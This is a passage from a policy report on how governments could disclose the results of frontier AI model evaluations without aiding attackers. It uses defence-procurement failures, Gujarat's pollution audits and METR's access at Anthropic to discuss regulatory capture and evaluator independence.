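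The fear is reasonable, because an AI model could read 25 years of reports and look for weaknesses that no single report reveals. But the reports had been public for years, so any serious adversary probably has copies. POGO also found that anyone with the old addresses could still open the files on the department's website on August 17. It has since posted its own copies, and argues that the removal appears to break federal law.

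By then the office was also much smaller. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a reorganisation. The memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), said that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the results:

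| | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 89 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025), then 45 (January 2026) |
| Programmes on the oversight list | 265 (2024) | 173 (2025) |

Other sources give different initial staff numbers. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025), for instance, reported a cut from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members. It quoted former officials who thought the office's second opinions might get worse but safety might not suffer.

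GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. A letter from two Democratic members of Congress quotes more of GAO's findings (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). For about two months, staff had no access to the main database of test results, because Hegseth's order had ended the contract with the research institute that ran it. They also had trouble getting into the secure rooms for reading classified material.

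The last problem, a lack of secure workspace, matters most for secret programmes. An official can have the right clearance and the legal right to see a file, but be unable to do the job without a secure place to read it. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the office needs more secure workspace, and whether the law should explicitly require it to oversee classified programmes. An AI oversight body would need to solve the same practical problems.

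It's less clear why Hegseth made the cuts. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites unnamed sources who said the cuts were partly a response to the office's plans to oversee testing of Golden Dome, the president's missile defence project. If so, the Pentagon, as the buyer, weakened its own testing office for doing its job. This would be a serious failure of oversight, but it would be capture only if contractors had brought it about. The two members of Congress asked whether industry representatives had helped decide which programmes to drop from the oversight list, but nobody has shown that they did.

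The office still does useful work. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) runs to more than 340 pages and covers dozens of named programmes, including the F-35 fighter and a hypersonic missile. The office's acting director, Carroll Quade, wrote that it had maintained its objectivity and independence and that it was supporting Hegseth's plan to deliver weapons faster. Both could be true, but an office that supports faster delivery may find it harder to recommend stopping a programme.

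Congress has had limited success in protecting the office. After the cuts, it passed a law directing the Secretary of Defense to request enough money for the office to carry out its duties. According to the Office of Senator Warren, the department had still offered no justification for the cuts a year later. On August 31, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) described members of Congress as still demanding answers about the missing reports.

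Members of Congress could at least complain about cuts to an office whose size, duties and past reports were public. If the NSA halved the team that tests frontier models, a few members of the intelligence committees might learn of it, but they would find it harder to rally support because they couldn't discuss the details.

### Two secret programmes that failed

In 1988 the US Navy gave McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics a fixed-price contract worth about $4.8 billion to develop the A-12, a stealth attack aircraft. The work was so secret that even most people with high clearances couldn't see its files. In April 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress that the programme was going well. Weeks later, the contractors admitted that they would miss the date for the first flight and exceed the contract's price ceiling. Cheney cancelled the aircraft in January 1991.

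A Navy inquiry in late 1990 found that people inside the programme had seen signs of a large overrun, but managers had preferred more optimistic estimates. The inquiry blamed a wider culture in which officials were reluctant to pass on bad news, and warned that the same thing could happen elsewhere. The failure looks mostly like poor management. Competition was also weak, since the rival team of companies reportedly never submitted a final bid. The fixed price also gave the winners a reason to hide their losses.

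Secrecy made the failure harder to notice, because few people could check the optimistic estimates. Secrecy also made blame harder to assign. The contractors argued in court that the government had withheld what it knew about stealth technology, but the government said that trying this claim would expose state secrets. In 2011 the Supreme Court decided that if the courts couldn't hear the contractors' defence, the government couldn't collect on its own claim either. The two sides settled 23 years after the cancellation, in 2014.

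The NSA's Trailblazer programme was supposed to help analysts find useful intelligence in the growing mass of digital communications. In 2002 several former NSA employees and a former House Intelligence Committee staff member complained to the Pentagon's inspector general. They said the agency was wasting money on Trailblazer and had passed over ThinThread, a cheaper system its own staff had built.

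In December 2004, the inspector general finished an audit that supported much of the complaint. It found that the NSA was using its resources inefficiently and might end up with a less capable system that took longer to build and cost more. The NSA continued Trailblazer for more than a year before abandoning it, by which time the program had reportedly cost over $1 billion. The audit became public in 2011, with much of the text blacked out.

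Cleared insiders did quite well at finding the problem with Trailblazer but were much less successful at getting the agency to act on it. Some people the auditors interviewed feared that their managers would punish them for talking, so other problems may have gone unreported.

The case also weakens the idea that one well-informed committee can replace scrutiny by everyone else. A House staff member with the right clearances knew about the programme's troubles years before it ended, but she could not tell the public, and the NSA's leaders disagreed with her. In the A-12 case, Congress relied on what the Defense Secretary told it, and he seems to have relied on what the Navy told him.

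These two cases don't prove that secrecy caused either failure. The M16 and the Sergeant York also had serious problems, though neither programme was secret. Large technical projects often fail when managers are too optimistic and have no real alternative supplier. Secrecy probably made both failures last longer and cost more by reducing the number of people who could object, but two cases can't show by how much.

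### Why there are so few numbers on classified programmes

There is very little quantitative evidence on classified programmes. There seems to be no good published comparison of how often classified and unclassified weapons run over budget, or of how often contractors influence the officials in charge of each. The studies with the best data don't make either comparison. Carril and colleagues look at small routine purchases, and GAO's counts of former officials don't separate out those who worked on secret programmes.

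Researchers can't get the costs, test results or names they would need to compare classified programmes with unclassified ones. Even with this data, a simple comparison might mislead them, because the government tends to classify its most ambitious projects, which would be more likely to go wrong whether or not they were secret. There are also far fewer major classified programmes than banks or small contracts.

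The cases that do become public aren't typical either. People know about the A-12 because it ended in a huge lawsuit, and about Trailblazer because insiders complained. Secret programmes that worked well or failed quietly may stay secret, so these two cases don't show that most classified programmes are badly run.

An auditor with access to the files could do better. GAO used confidential tax records to count former officials at each contractor, then published the totals, listing any company's count of ten or fewer only as "10 or fewer". It could also compare the delays and overruns of classified and unclassified programmes without naming any weapon, if Congress asked it to and the agencies gave its staff access.

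## What could be published without giving away dangerous detail

The US government could publish its testing rules, its decisions and most of its reasons without giving attackers much help. This is also the information outsiders need most in order to detect capture. Releasing the test tasks and the attacks a model produces would be far more dangerous, and the public would learn less from them about whether the regulator is doing its job.

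A government can publish each part of an evaluation immediately, publish it after a delay, publish it with the sensitive passages removed, or show it only to overseers with security clearances.

### The rules and the threshold

The government should publish the rules immediately. Outsiders could then tell whether policy had shifted in the industry's favour, and the companies that have already read the framework would lose their head start.

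Leaks are a poor substitute for publication. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework states that it doesn't restrict open-weight models after their release. A company that releases such models would like to rely on this promise, but it can't quote a document it hasn't seen, and officials could delete the sentence without outsiders noticing. Axios also found it unclear whether a foreign government could become a trusted partner.

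Publishing the rules might help a developer find loopholes, such as presenting a new model as an update to an old one. But the largest developers, which can afford the best lawyers, have already read the rules. Officials could remove any passages in the framework that describe how the government stores the models it reviews.

The government could immediately publish a definition of the threshold in words, such as "can take over a small company's network without human help", and show the exact score only to cleared overseers. The definition would be enough to tell companies roughly which models to submit.

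The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before Congress, publicly defines its terms without revealing anything that would help an attacker. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, although computing power is only a rough guide to how well a model can hack. Its definition of a catastrophic risk includes a single incident in which a model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

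If the agency publishes the threshold's wording but not its score, officials could still raise the secret score a week before testing a favoured company's model. Overseers with security clearance could check for this, and the agency could publish the date of every change. It could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the threshold document, a short code computed from the text that would be different if anyone edited it. The agency could then prove to a court or an inspector years later that it hadn't moved the threshold. It would need to add some random text to the document before computing the fingerprint, so that nobody could find the score by trying every possible number.

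### The tests and their results

Only cleared overseers should see the test tasks while they are in use, because developers and attackers could train on them. But outsiders then couldn't tell if a captured agency had made the test too easy.

The agency could still publish how many tasks the test included, what kind they were, and how much time and computing power the testers had. The time matters because a low score after two days means much less than the same score after three weeks. The agency could also publish harmless tasks after a delay. A task built around an unfixed software flaw should stay secret until the flaw is fixed, and a task about making a pathogen may never be safe to publish.

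It seems best for the agency to publish a redacted version of the results when the model is released. This version can include the scores, failures and caveats, so that readers can judge whether the decision fits the evidence, and leave out the transcripts that contain attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute did roughly this for Mythos Preview. Publishing good scores could make a model more attractive to thieves, but developers usually advertise their models' abilities anyway.

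### Decisions, reasons and names

Publishing a regulator's decisions probably does the most to change how it behaves, since US bank regulators issued more orders once they had to publish them. An AI agency should publish each decision with redacted reasons, but only after the review is over. Announcing a review of an unreleased model could attract spies and move share prices before anyone knew whether the model was dangerous. The agency would also need a deadline for publishing, or a model that is never released could stay secret indefinitely.

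Written reasons are only useful if they are specific. "The model presented national security risks" would fit almost any decision. A better notice might state that the model took over a simulated company network in 4 of 10 attempts, that this met the published definition, and that the developer fixed two weaknesses in its safeguards before officials approved a wider release. Readers could then ask for an explanation if the agency later cleared a similar model that succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

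The names of those who took part also need to be disclosed in different ways. The agency can name the developer and the government offices involved when it announces the decision. Individual testers could become targets for foreign spies, so only cleared overseers should see their names. The agency could publish the names of trusted partners at general release, when early access is no longer worth stealing. It might have to wait longer if the partners keep a version with weaker safeguards than the public one. Organisations that applied and failed might not want competitors to know, so the agency could give their names to overseers and publish only the total.

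The criteria for choosing trusted partners could be published now. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that NIST publish criteria based on what an organisation does, after consulting the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security's cyber agency. Federal agencies with clearances would keep the final say. A criterion might cover companies that run power grids or maintain software used in hospitals.

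Such criteria would give a rejected company a standard to cite without revealing any partner's identity. But if 500 organisations qualified for 20 places, the agency could still show favouritism, so it would also need to say how it chooses among them.

### One model under three levels of secrecy

For example, a developer might submit a model on March 1 that crosses the hacking threshold. The government would hold it for 30 days, 20 trusted partners would get it on March 31, and the public would get it on June 1.

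Under full secrecy, officials publish nothing and decide for themselves what to tell Congress. Under partial disclosure, the rules and the definition are already public. A cleared congressional committee gets the full file on March 31, and on June 1 the agency publishes its decision, redacted reasons and results, and the names of the partners. Under full disclosure, the agency publishes the entire file on March 31.

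| | Full secrecy | Partial disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalist | Only leaks and whatever the developer announces | Why officials held the model, for how long, and who got it early, but not whether the tests were hard enough | All of this two months sooner, plus the tasks and transcripts |
| Rival developer | The rules, if officials invited it to the briefing; otherwise very little | The rules, and how officials applied them to a competitor | Also the exact score to stay below, tasks to train on, and perhaps the competitor's trade secrets |
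| Congressional committee | Whatever officials choose to share | The full file, including the exact threshold and rejected applicants | The same file, which members can now discuss in public |
| Attacker | Little, without an inside source | Roughly what the model can do and, from June 1, who had it first | Working attacks, graded tasks to train on, and 20 places to try to steal the model from |

Partial disclosure gives the journalist, the rival and the committee most of what they need to look for favouritism. It gives the attacker fairly little, because by June 1 anyone can use the public version of the model. Full disclosure mostly helps the attacker, though it would also let the journalist check the tests.

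Partial disclosure would also help the committee act on its findings, which cleared insiders struggled to do in the defence cases. If the definition and the decision were public, a member of Congress could say, without revealing anything classified, that the agency wasn't following its own definition.

The main weakness is timing, since 20 companies have an advantage from March 31 to June 1 that the public can't examine. If officials chose those companies corruptly, the damage would be done before the names were published, although the prospect of publication might have deterred some of the corruption.

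### Contact logs, counts and notices of job moves

An agency could publish a contact log every three months, listing the meetings, calls and messages between officials and a company. Each entry would give the date, the people involved and the subject, but leave out the details of any security flaw. A log covering the White House could have shown whether Amazon's chief executive raised concerns there before the June letter to Anthropic.

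Testers talk to developers constantly about technical matters, so a log of every message would be long and useless. The log should cover only contacts about the rules, the decision, its timing and the choice of partners. Officials could still leave out an awkward phone call, but if the companies had to keep logs too, an inspector could check the two sets against each other for gaps. A log shows only who had access, and an official who met a developer ten times may still have ruled against that developer.

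Counts are even simpler to publish. CAISI has said how many evaluations it completed, but it would be more useful to also report how many models officials covered, cleared, restricted or failed to finish reviewing, and how long each group took. With so few models, these counts can be misleading. Suppose the agency clears 8 of 10 models from established developers and 5 of 10 from newcomers. If chance alone decided which 13 of the 20 models it cleared, established developers would do at least this well about 17% of the time, so the gap is only weak evidence of favouritism. The same percentages among 200 models would be very unlikely to arise by chance, but it could take years to review that many.

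Small counts can also reveal confidential information. If the agency reports that it evaluated one model this quarter, and only one developer has delayed a launch, readers could infer which model it was. Publishing annual totals instead would reduce this problem.

Finally, an agency could publish a notice when someone who tests models or makes decisions about them leaves to work for a developer. Cleared overseers could then reread that person's recent work on the company's models. The official and the agency should have to report the move, rather than the developer, because big defence contractors did not know how many former officials they employed. A notice is also much milder than a ban on taking the job. For intelligence staff whose identities are secret, the notice could go only to the overseers.

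### Proposals in Congress

Two related proposals would write some disclosure rules into law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act with four colleagues. In July, the same six members introduced one part of the draft as a bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

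The terms of the draft below come from Office of Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*.

| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status | 269-page discussion draft, released June 4, 2026 | H.R. 9925, introduced July 23, 2026 |
| "Large" developer | More than $500 million in revenue | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
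| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone could soon die or be seriously hurt | 72 hours, plus a report to law enforcement within 24 hours if someone could soon die or be seriously hurt |
| State laws | Blocks laws on AI model development for three years | Blocks state rules on frontier AI disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date |
| Whistleblowers at AI companies | Protected from retaliation | No provision |

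LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced, with no later action listed as of September 9. The bill will expire if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

Both proposals would make large developers publish a safety framework, including their risk thresholds. The FRONTIER Act would also require a developer to publish the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments by the time it releases each new model. If the developer first releases the model under a confidentiality agreement for security reasons, it could delay the public report but would have to send the report to the Commerce Department. In the hypothetical case above, officials would have the report by March 31 and the public would have it by June 1.

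The bill's rules for the government are more useful against regulatory capture. The Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order to restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to include written reasons and the conditions for lifting the order in any final order, publish it, and explain any redactions. Congress would get a copy of every emergency order within three days and a report on all of them at least twice a year.

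However, the Secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, which the bill doesn't require anyone to publish. If the Secretary lifted the order early, the written reasons for lifting it would become public, but if it ran out, the government wouldn't have to publish any reasons. The government could therefore keep a model off the market for six weeks, more than twice as long as the controls on Anthropic lasted, without telling the public why. The developer could publish the order itself, but it might not want to annoy the people deciding its case.

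The bill would make this procedure the only way for the government to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might have prevented the June letter to Anthropic. But the Commerce Secretary later cited "diversion risks" when explaining why those controls were lifted, so officials could argue that export controls serve another purpose and fall outside the rule.

Neither proposal appears to require contact logs or notices when officials take jobs with developers. The FRONTIER Act doesn't mention the White House framework, so passing it wouldn't by itself make the framework public, but it would require the Commerce Department to seek public comment on its own new rules. Nolan quotes Trahan's view that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

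The proposals could also reduce transparency by displacing California's disclosure rules, which would leave less to fall back on if federal officials enforced their own rules weakly. This risk is limited because state attorneys general could choose to receive some of the reports and sue over violations. Scott Peters, one of the sponsors, prefers uniform standards to a "fifty-state patchwork", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte.

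The June draft would also extend the Cybersecurity Act of 2015 until 2035. The government cites part of that law to justify withholding the framework and its messages about trusted partners, so a proposal meant to increase openness could preserve a legal ground for secrecy. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) pointed out that Congress might have to decide whether to renew the law's protections by September 30, while the records the group wanted were still secret. Those records would be much less useful if they were released after such a vote.

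CAISI could resume publishing, as Senator Ted Budd has requested, without a new law. In his June letter to the National Cyber Director and the head of the White House science office, Budd (2026) argued that published findings help outside researchers and that CAISI should keep working alongside the NSA. But he asked for publication only "to the extent possible". He set no deadline and didn't specify who decides what is possible, so officials could satisfy the request by publishing very little.

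### Paperwork and selective disclosure

Disclosure rules can produce many pages with little information in them, as the wordier bank orders after 1989 suggest. In September, the White House science office gave Protect Democracy 132 pages of records. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that almost everything was blacked out, apart from signs that the office's director and the US chief technology officer had taken part in the discussions.

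A short form with fixed questions would help. The agency could be required to state which part of the published definition a model met, how many days the testers had, whether they ran out of time, whether anyone overruled them, and what the developer changed before release. Officials could still answer badly, but a blank or evasive answer is easier to notice on a one-page form than in a long report.

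It's harder to stop companies from choosing what the public sees. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers make their own redactions, but they have to explain each one and send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy. The bill also bans knowingly false or misleading statements in their reports on new models, with fines of up to $1 million a day. But developers write the frameworks that determine which risks they assess, so a company could follow the law and still avoid an awkward test.

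The bill's procedure for challenging excessive redactions covers only certain outside assessments, which the largest developers must commission. Only federal officials and participating state attorneys general can use it, and the Commerce Department decides the result. If the industry had captured the department, this safeguard would fail when the public most needed it. The bill also exempts from FOIA the assessment materials that the department receives, so a journalist couldn't use it to get them.

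The system would depend less on the department's good faith if a judge or an independent inspector could review disputed redactions at an outsider's request, and if the agency published its own results and reasons instead of relying on the developer's account. The FDA's experience supports the second change, because drug companies rarely disclosed why the FDA had refused to review their applications.

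Even a fairly dull record can be useful later. If a model causes serious harm a year after its release, investigators could compare what the agency wrote at the time with what its testers had found. An official who expects such a comparison has a reason to write down any doubts.

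## Can independent evaluators stay independent?

Independent evaluators are testers who are neither the developer nor the deciding agency. They report more honestly when someone else checks their work and the company they examine doesn't choose or pay them. The best evidence comes from audits of polluting factories in India. AI evaluators meet only some of these conditions. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, took no payment from Anthropic for its latest review of the company. But Anthropic invited METR, controls what it sees and can remove parts of what it publishes.

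### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its dirtier factories to submit a yearly pollution audit, usually by a private firm that the factory hires and pays. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose its licence over an inaccurate report. But factories could often buy an audit for less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors probably didn't take them.

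Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test an alternative. They randomly put about half of 473 factories into a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per factory. Factories in the old system paid about 24,000.
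3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per factory and the least accurate 35,000.

The old system was badly corrupted. Auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Most of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported that a factory was within the limit in about 29% of readings. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

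Factories in the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest factories cut their pollution most, probably because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for them.

Some firms audited factories under both systems at the same time, and they were more truthful under the new one. This suggests that the incentives mattered more than the auditors' character.

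Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could simply pocket a higher fee. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. They caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

The experiment directly tested whether it matters who chooses an evaluator and who pays it. Independence may also depend on who controls the evaluator's access and who can stop it publishing. Gujarat's law had largely settled these two questions, since a factory that refused an audit risked closure and the report went to the regulator as well as the factory. Still, about three in ten factories in the study filed no audit in a given year. No comparable law settles these questions for METR's work at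 Anthropic.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | The factory | Random draw | Anthropic |
| Who pays? | The factory | Central fund | METR's own funders |
| Who controls access? | The law requires an audit | The law requires an audit | Anthropic |
| Who can stop publication? | Nobody; the regulator must get the report | Nobody; the regulator must get the report | Anthropic can't veto a report but can require redactions |

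### METR inside Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR roughly the access its own employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help criminals or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the information and publish their conclusions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

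*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto a report, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR can publicly say whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

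Anthropic compared the researchers to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Those examiners can be timid, as the New York Fed's were. But unlike a bank, Anthropic can choose the researchers who examine it and dismiss them.

On November 5, METR published its first big review of this kind, which aimed to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, holding about 15 interviews and examining internal data. METR accepted no payment, but it did accept free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

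METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this report, while the terms it announced in October limit redactions to much narrower categories. The difference might be because the work began two months before the announcement. The next few reports will show whether Anthropic redacts less under the narrower terms.

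Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the information could help other AI developers go faster. This is plausible, and someone who fears an AI race might want these details hidden too, but it is also convenient for a company with competitors. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

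Redactions this heavy aren't inevitable. Earlier in 2026, METR studied the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from the cases it points out. The subject probably matters, since data on how quickly a company is improving its models are more useful to a rival than data on the risk from its agents.

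### Is METR independent?

Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that the company couldn't take away.

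Kwak would expect cultural capture where social ties like these exist. The ties don't show that it has happened, and a field this small may have few experts without them. An agency could at least publish the ties and keep people from reviewing companies where they have close personal relationships.

Money seems to be less of a problem than access. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need fees from developers, but it still needs them to grant access. If an evaluator's reputation depends on seeing what nobody else outside the company can see, a developer can punish a harsh report by offering less access next time. This puts pressure on the evaluator, though more subtly than when a factory hires a more lenient auditor.

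So far, METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of the company's February risk report, on the dangers of AI that automates AI research, and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR then published an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly.

The November review led to another disagreement. Anthropic's public report in August had stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which is the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below 2 but called a higher figure plausible, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic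 risk from its July models was low, but concludes that they had plausibly crossed the threshold already.

These are encouraging signs, though neither disagreement stopped a profitable release. Outsiders also can't see any criticism that METR softened or dropped before publication.

### How much an evaluator gets to see

A developer can influence an evaluation without changing the report, by giving the evaluator too little time or too limited a version of the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access so that people can state clearly which one an evaluator had.

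| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the developer explains | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (black-box) | Send prompts and read the answers, including from versions without safeguards | Basic facts about the training data, the company's own tests and the safeguards | At least 20 working days |
| 2 (grey-box) | Also train it further on chosen data, and see how likely it thought each possible next word was | Also how the company ran its tests | At least 20 working days |
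| 3 (white-box) | Also inspect and change its internal calculations | Also full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 working days |

The levels of access matter because an evaluator who can only send prompts may miss a dangerous ability. A model might fail a hacking task because it can't do it, because its training taught it to refuse, or because the evaluator asked in the wrong way. Training the model further can help evaluators work out which explanation is right. More time also reduces false alarms, since evaluators can repeat a test that gave a surprising result.

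Charnock and colleagues think that developers could offer level 2 access today without much security risk. They knew of no outside evaluator who had tried full white-box methods on a closed model. But they relied on public information, so some evaluators may have had more access than the researchers knew about.

Evaluators have often had much less time than recommended in the table. Outside testers had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. Under Executive Order 14409, the US government can expect at most 30 days, or 20 to 22 weekdays, which is about the minimum in the EU code.

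METR's November review doesn't fit any of the levels. Its staff saw an unusual amount of internal data, but Brinsa reports that they neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. They could check Anthropic's reasoning but not test those models. Charnock and colleagues warn that one kind of access can't simply replace another.

Companies have real reasons to limit access. An evaluator that works with several developers could accidentally reveal one company's methods to another, or be hacked. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes nobody reached sensitive information. To reduce these risks, Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts, logs of everything an evaluator opens, and running tests on the developer's own servers.

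Access to an unchanged version of the model would also make back-checks like Gujarat's possible. A second team could repeat a random fifth of the first team's tests. If the first team had falsified five of 100 results, a random check of 20 would include at least one false result about 68% of the time. With ten false results, the chance would be about 90%. Because a model's score can vary from one attempt to the next, the second team would have to run each test several times before accusing anyone.

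Random assignment would be harder to copy. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while only a few groups can test frontier models well, and those groups have different skills. An agency could still pick a group at random from a short list for each review, which would at least stop a developer from always choosing the friendliest one.

### OpenAI's assessors and three dismissals

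OpenAI announced its own arrangement in mid-November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It reached agreements with the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Four assessors could make it harder for one timid group to hide a problem, but only if their work overlaps, because groups that study different subjects don't check each other's results. A delay in publication could also matter a lot if the public reads about a danger only after a model has gone on sale.

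Evaluators also need people inside the company to talk to them, and a dispute at OpenAI shows how this can go wrong. On October 9, the company announced it had fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job.

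Outsiders don't have the evidence to decide who is right. A company can have a sensible rule about confidential information and still enforce it unfairly. But the effect on evaluators could be similar whoever is right, because employees who aren't sure what they may tell METR will probably tell it less. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

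A written rule could reduce this risk. Before a review starts, the developer and the evaluator could agree on a short list of subjects that staff may not discuss. Staff would be free to answer any other question without asking a manager, and the evaluator could report how often someone refused.

### Research centres that the government funds

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both helps set the standard for covered models and decides which ones meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These centres, which include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, work mainly for the government.

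The centres already have secure buildings and experienced staff. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP, the government's scheme for approving cloud services.

This would be a good defence against influence from developers, but a weaker one against pressure from officials. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose and fund the assessors, and both the department and the NSA want to use the models. The Federation of American Scientists presents the centres' existing relationships with these agencies as an advantage, and those relationships would help the centres start quickly. But a centre that told the NSA it was wrong would be criticising part of the department that funds it. When the department cut its own test office in 2025,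 it also ended one research institute's contract.

For example, the Defense Department was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time of the June controls on the company's models. A centre that relied on the department would have struggled to convince critics that officials had acted fairly.

Congress could make the centres more independent by funding this work separately through multi-year contracts. An office outside the Defense Department could randomly assign a centre to each model, and a second centre could repeat some of the tests. Under a voluntary system, the developer would still control access to the model, and the government could still classify the centre's report.

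### A self-regulator that the industry funds

Another reported idea is an AI version of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices US stockbrokers. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA and pay its fees. FINRA inspects them and can fine or ban them, and the SEC oversees FINRA.

An AI body of this kind would have some of the strengths of the Gujarat system. Developers would pay into a common fund, so none would pay its own examiner directly. If the law made membership compulsory, a developer couldn't refuse an inspection.

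But Gujarat's factories didn't run the fund that paid their auditors, while AI developers might expect seats on the new body's board in return for their money. A few large developers would probably provide most of its funding, so losing the support of one could be a serious problem. FINRA, by contrast, has thousands of member firms, and most of them matter little to its budget. The largest AI developers could also push for the sort of entry barriers Stigler described.

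FINRA's record is mixed. FINRA and its predecessor inspected Bernard Madoff's brokerage without uncovering his fraud, which he ran through an advisory business that FINRA had no power to inspect. The SEC, whose budget the industry doesn't control, also missed the fraud, so industry funding can't fully explain the failure.

*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that advisers with a record of misconduct were much more likely than others to offend, and that many who lost their jobs over it found new ones in the industry. This suggests that discipline was too weak, though nobody knows how advisers would have behaved without FINRA. The study was possible only because FINRA publishes advisers' disciplinary records. If an AI self-regulator kept its findings secret, outside researchers could not check its work in this way.

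### A public verdict without the evidence

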